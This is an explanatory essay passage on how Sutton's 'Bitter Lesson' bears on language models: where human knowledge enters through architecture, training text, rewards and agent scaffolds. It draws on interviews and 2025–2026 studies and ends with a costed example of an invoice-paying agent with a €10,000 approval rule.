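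Teney and colleagues changed only the activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. Standard models use the same fixed curves for every subject. The researchers first let a group of models adjust the shape of two curves while learning from one dataset. They then kept only the curves, which are defined by 128 numbers in total, and trained new models from scratch with the curves frozen.

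Curves tuned to a dataset improved results on all seven datasets. On a set of mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.0% in a four-layer model and from 88.4% to 89.7% in a twelve-layer one. The gains were often specific to the subject. Curves tuned to mathematics made models worse at English and code, while curves tuned to English did about as well on mathematics as the standard ones. When the researchers shuffled the text in the first stage, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed the structure, the resulting curves worked very poorly, so the useful curves had evidently captured something about how the text was organised.

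This is good evidence that a specialised inductive bias can help a language model, but the bias is not built-in knowledge in Sutton's sense. A learning procedure found the curves from data, using extra computation in the first stage, and nobody wrote down any facts about mathematics or English. Someone who believes the bitter lesson could welcome the result as another case where learning improved on a human design choice.

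The study also can't yet be sorted under case A, B or C. Its models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. The gain persisted when Teney and colleagues made the models deeper and trained them on up to about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, but they say that whether scaling will eventually remove the gain is "a key open question".

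## What counts as built-in knowledge in language models and agents

In 2026 people often cite "The Bitter Lesson" on both sides of arguments about language models, pointing either to the enormous computation that goes into the models or to the human writing they learn from. To judge such a citation, a reader has to ask where in the system the human knowledge is, and it can be in any of four places.

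- The architecture is the design of the network before it has learned anything.
- The training data is the text and other material that the network learns from.
- The reward is the score that a system tries to raise during reinforcement learning.
- The agent scaffold is the instructions, tools and fixed workflow that people write around a language model so that it can carry out tasks.

Sutton gives the architecture's designers much of the credit for how well models handle new problems. He told Patel that the usual training method finds a solution to the problems a model has seen, but does nothing to make that solution carry over to others. When it does carry over, he said, "The researchers did it", by trying designs until one worked. Trying designs takes human effort, but not knowledge of a subject such as law or chemistry. Most of the dispute is about the other three places.

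### Human text

In the same 2025 interview, Patel pointed out that people use the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton answered that the models clearly use massive computation, but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Adding more knowledge improves them, he said, so "it feels good", as building in knowledge always has. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to perform much better and scale further, because they won't be limited by the amount of data on the internet. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, because a method that relies less on human knowledge would have overtaken them.

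Sutton is using "human knowledge" more broadly here than in the essay, where he meant what researchers write into a system. A language model learns the rules of French grammar from text, without anyone writing them in. In the essay's narrower sense, language models are therefore a success for learning and computation. That is in doubt only if human knowledge also includes what people wrote down for other people.

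Rogers argues in her ICLR Blogposts article that "The Bitter Lesson" leaves "a giant loophole for handcrafted resources used for training". She thinks readers went wrong by following Sutton's analogy with chess and Go. A program can generate games using only computation, choose which positions to practise, and get information of uniform quality. But people have to write text, developers have to take what exists, and the quality depends on why the author wrote it. Synthetic text doesn't solve the problem, in her view, because the model that generates it learned from people. She concludes that scaling has made language models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge.

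Rogers's most telling example is data ablation, in which developers select training text to raise scores on benchmarks they have chosen in advance. Researchers once wrote hundreds of language patterns by hand, and Rogers thinks they now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. This comes close to what Sutton criticised, and much closer than training on ordinary web pages does, because researchers are deciding what the system should know about a subject.

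Rogers limits her claim to fields where human knowledge is a large part of what a model has to represent. The claim is weaker in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer without human input. Patel mentioned that language models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on human text followed by reinforcement learning.

Patel based his disagreement with Sutton on that combination. He suggested that a model trained on human text gets some answers right from the start, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Sutton rejected this, saying that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at the truth, and that a system that only imitates people has no goal and so no right answer to guess at. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel accepted some of the criticism but argued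 that imitation learning is "continuous with and complementary to" reinforcement learning. He had explained the continuity in the interview by comparing next-word prediction to reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, since in both the model makes a guess that is then checked.

Patel is right about what works today, at least in mathematics. Sutton didn't deny the Olympiad result but said mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, while it has to learn the consequences of an action in the world. His prediction is also about the long run. In Go, the head start from human games lasted about a day, but AlphaGo Zero could play as many games against itself as it needed, and nobody can simulate the rest of the world as accurately with so little computation.

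### Sutton's forecast in 2026

In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They are a positive example because they made it possible to use far more computation, and a negative one because the internet is finite and relying on it may eventually hold them back. He called them an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he estimated to be 20 or 25% of intelligence.

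Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, asked whether synthetic data could replace human text when it runs out. Sutton called that "a big mistake". His co-founder Javed said people still have to judge which synthetic data is good, and asked who would produce it if the engineers at the big AI companies all went on vacation. Huang replied that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers build those simulators and repair them whenever they turn out not to match real roads. He wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience and correct them as they go.

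Javed objected less to human text than Sutton had with Patel. He said developers can do as much training in advance as they like, and that the big disagreement is about what happens next, because most models stop learning once people start using them. The interviewers named the coding company Cursor as an exception. Javed agreed, but said that Cursor pools data from many users into each update, so nobody can teach the model something for their own use. His view of advance training is close to Patel's idea of human text as a starting point. But Javed doubts that developers could add Oak Lab's learning algorithms to an existing model, and thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch.

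The forecast is still unresolved. Sutton and Javed hope to have much better continual learning "in the next couple years", and they were also talking to Sequoia about investment, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. A second company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing a similar idea. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported that Silver, a former student of Sutton's who worked on AlphaGo, had left to found it. Huang and Lin, who are investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company aims to build a system with "No pre-training. No imitation."

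Meanwhile, language models that start from human text have kept improving quickly, so nobody can yet cite them as a method that has plateaued. But developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, so their progress doesn't show that human text alone would have been enough.

### The reward

Even a system that learned only from experience would need a reward, and people often have to define it. Sutton told Patel that the reward can be anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. A reward for office work is harder to define. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that all the fields in Sutton's essay have goals that are easy to measure, whereas most organisations struggle to say what they want, and people learn to game whatever measure an organisation chooses. Rogers adds that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks current reinforcement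 learning for language models takes more knowledge engineering than training on text does.

A reward for solving the customer's problem lets the system find its own method. A reward for each step of an approved procedure builds in the designer's idea of how to do the job, so Sutton's criticism applies to it much more directly.

### Agent scaffolds

The argument about scaffolds is more practical, because the people who write them can often see the effect of a new model within months. Zmiev (2026) claims in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* that "For every AI workflow we define, the next model makes it useless." For example, programmers used to tell models to reason step by step, until OpenAI's o1 did so without being told. Later they wrote planning stages to keep agents on track, and Zmiev says GPT-5.4 made those unnecessary too. These are one user's judgements, not measurements. Zmiev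 concedes that many skills (reusable files of instructions for an agent) and guardrails still matter, and that small models running on people's own computers still need many of the old workflows.

Zmiev's extension of the essay to workflows around language models is reasonable, although Sutton wrote nothing about them. A fixed sequence of planning, writing and checking reflects someone's theory of how to do good work, and Sutton warned against building in "how we think we think".

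Zmiev's main evidence is weaker than it looks. In *agentic testing* (2026), Dan Luu had agents write a program for the Zstd compression format and counted how often the program passed every hidden test. Luu tried 26 prompts, most of which named a testing method or tool, and four skills, running each 80 times at each of two effort levels. As Zmiev says, agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and the popular skills underperformed. But the highest score came from a five-line skill that Luu had written in about two minutes. It instructed agents to work out where subtle bugs were likely and design checks that would expose them.

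Luu warns against reading much into the ranking, and the details don't suggest that the model no longer needed advice about testing. Agents tested badly with or without instructions, and when told to use a particular method, they usually applied it only superficially. When Luu asked for fuzzing (testing a program with random inputs), agents generated suitably structured inputs in only 10 of 160 runs, but found real bugs in half of those. Luu used a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can't show whether instructions matter less for newer models.

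Liana Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, compared successive models by giving questions about databases to a general coding agent and to agents that people had designed for such questions. With o3, from early 2025, the hand-designed agent was more accurate on one of the two benchmarks and used fewer tokens. With GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, the general agent was clearly more accurate on both. On the second benchmark, its accuracy was over 35 percentage points higher than with o3, and it needed about a quarter as many steps.

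This looks like case A, with hand-designed agents overtaken within about 18 months. However, the hand-designed agent tested on the first benchmark was only an approximation. Its developers had not released the full system, so the researchers used its published prompt and added one round of correction. The full system might have kept its lead for longer.

Other results suggest that scaffolds help strong models less. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), powerful models wrote scaffolds for the much weaker GPT-5.4-mini, and the best scaffold raised its score from 0.489 to 0.912. Gains were smaller for stronger models, which had fewer errors left to correct. A scaffold based on human ideas did slightly better, scoring 0.939 with the same small model.

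A scaffold doesn't have to contain knowledge of a subject. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studies one that searches through possible answers and checks them. On modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), a model trained to reason for longer matched this scaffold and eventually beat it. Because Sutton counts search as a general method, this result is an example of learning replacing search, not of computation replacing human knowledge.

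Scaffolds can still change what a strong model does. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. With Opus 4.5, agents read their answer off an image of a chart in 3% of runs under one scaffold and 62% under another. The second scaffold was less accurate, largely because of failures with fallback methods like this one. A poor scaffold can therefore reduce accuracy even if a good one adds little.

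#### General advice and local facts

A better model may not need advice on how to work, but it can't infer a company's private rules just by being more intelligent. Patel and colleagues similarly argue that models are taking over the reasoning but still lack knowledge of a particular organisation's data. In their study, over 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the question or the data, for example by using the wrong table or confusing two identifiers.

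Their own follow-up experiment is harder to classify. They showed GPT-5.6 Sol its work on 12 sample questions, had it write notes for itself, and tested it with those notes on 42 other questions. Notes aimed at accuracy raised the score by 19 percentage points, or about eight questions. These notes held only general advice, such as checking for ties at the cutoff of a ranking, because the researchers had told the model not to name any dataset. Much longer notes about the structure of the databases saved the agent some exploring but slightly lowered its accuracy, possibly because the agent relied on the notes too heavily.

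So general advice still helped a strong model in 2026. But the model wrote that advice itself in under three minutes, for about a dollar, and a team could ask the next model to write its own. Few people would call such advice human knowledge. The notes on database structure recorded facts that the agent could have looked up. The experiment didn't test facts that may not be in any database, such as which of two revenue figures the finance department treats as official.

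*The Humanoid Lesson* (Davis, 2026) calls this "tribal knowledge" and says AI changes nothing about it, since a brilliant new employee lacks it too. Davis recommends storing documents next to the code they describe and updating both together.

A model can also have knowledge and fail to use it. O'Reilly describes an agent that agreed an overloaded team should hire another person. When a colleague told it to consult the company's experts, it drew on a Google book about running large systems and recommended cutting repetitive work instead. O'Reilly thinks the model already knew much of this. His company sells access to that expert material, and he offers no evidence that the second answer was better. Still, the story shows that a short instruction can change a result without adding many new facts.

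### A decision for six months or five years

Suppose a company is building an agent to check and pay suppliers' invoices. The team has drafted a workflow in which the agent lists the items, compares each with the order and then adds up the total again. It has also drafted company rules, including one that a manager must approve any payment above €10,000.

The workflow costs €20,000 to write and test, and it prevents €5,000 of errors a month until a new model makes it unnecessary. After that, it costs €1,000 a month in delays and extra computation if the team leaves it in place. The table shows the total gain or loss.

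| New model arrives after (invented example) | Six months of use, workflow removed in time | Five years, workflow removed in time | Five years, workflow left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −€5,000 | −€5,000 | −€62,000 |
| 9 months | +€10,000 | +€25,000 | −€26,000 |
| Never | +€10,000 | +€280,000 | +€280,000 |

The workflow pays for itself after four months, so a plan to keep the agent for five years is no reason to leave the workflow out. This assumes that the team tests the agent without the workflow whenever a new model arrives and removes the workflow once it stops helping.

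If the team will use the workflow for six months, the essay mostly supports writing it. But Sutton doesn't say how long the short term would last for this team, and a team that rents its model benefits from new computation whenever the supplier releases an update. The workflow might not help even at first. Some of the instructions in Luu's test appeared to make agents worse immediately, which seems to conflict with Sutton's claim that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term".

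Over a five-year period, the essay supports keeping the workflow easy to remove and not designing the whole agent around it. It gives no good reason to leave out the approval rule. Sutton objects to building in discoveries about the world, but the €10,000 limit is a choice the company made and could change next year. An agent that hadn't seen the new figure couldn't find it through any amount of computation.

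An agent might eventually learn such rules as it works. Sutton told the podcaster Patel that nobody can teach an agent in advance all the "little idiosyncrasies" of the people it will work with, so it has to learn them itself. But an agent that learned the approval limit purely by trial and error would have to break it first, so the team should write the rule down and keep it current, whichever period it is planning for. The essay doesn't settle whether the rule belongs in the agent's instructions or in the payment software. The software is safer for a limit like this one, because it can block the payment even when the agent overlooks the rule.
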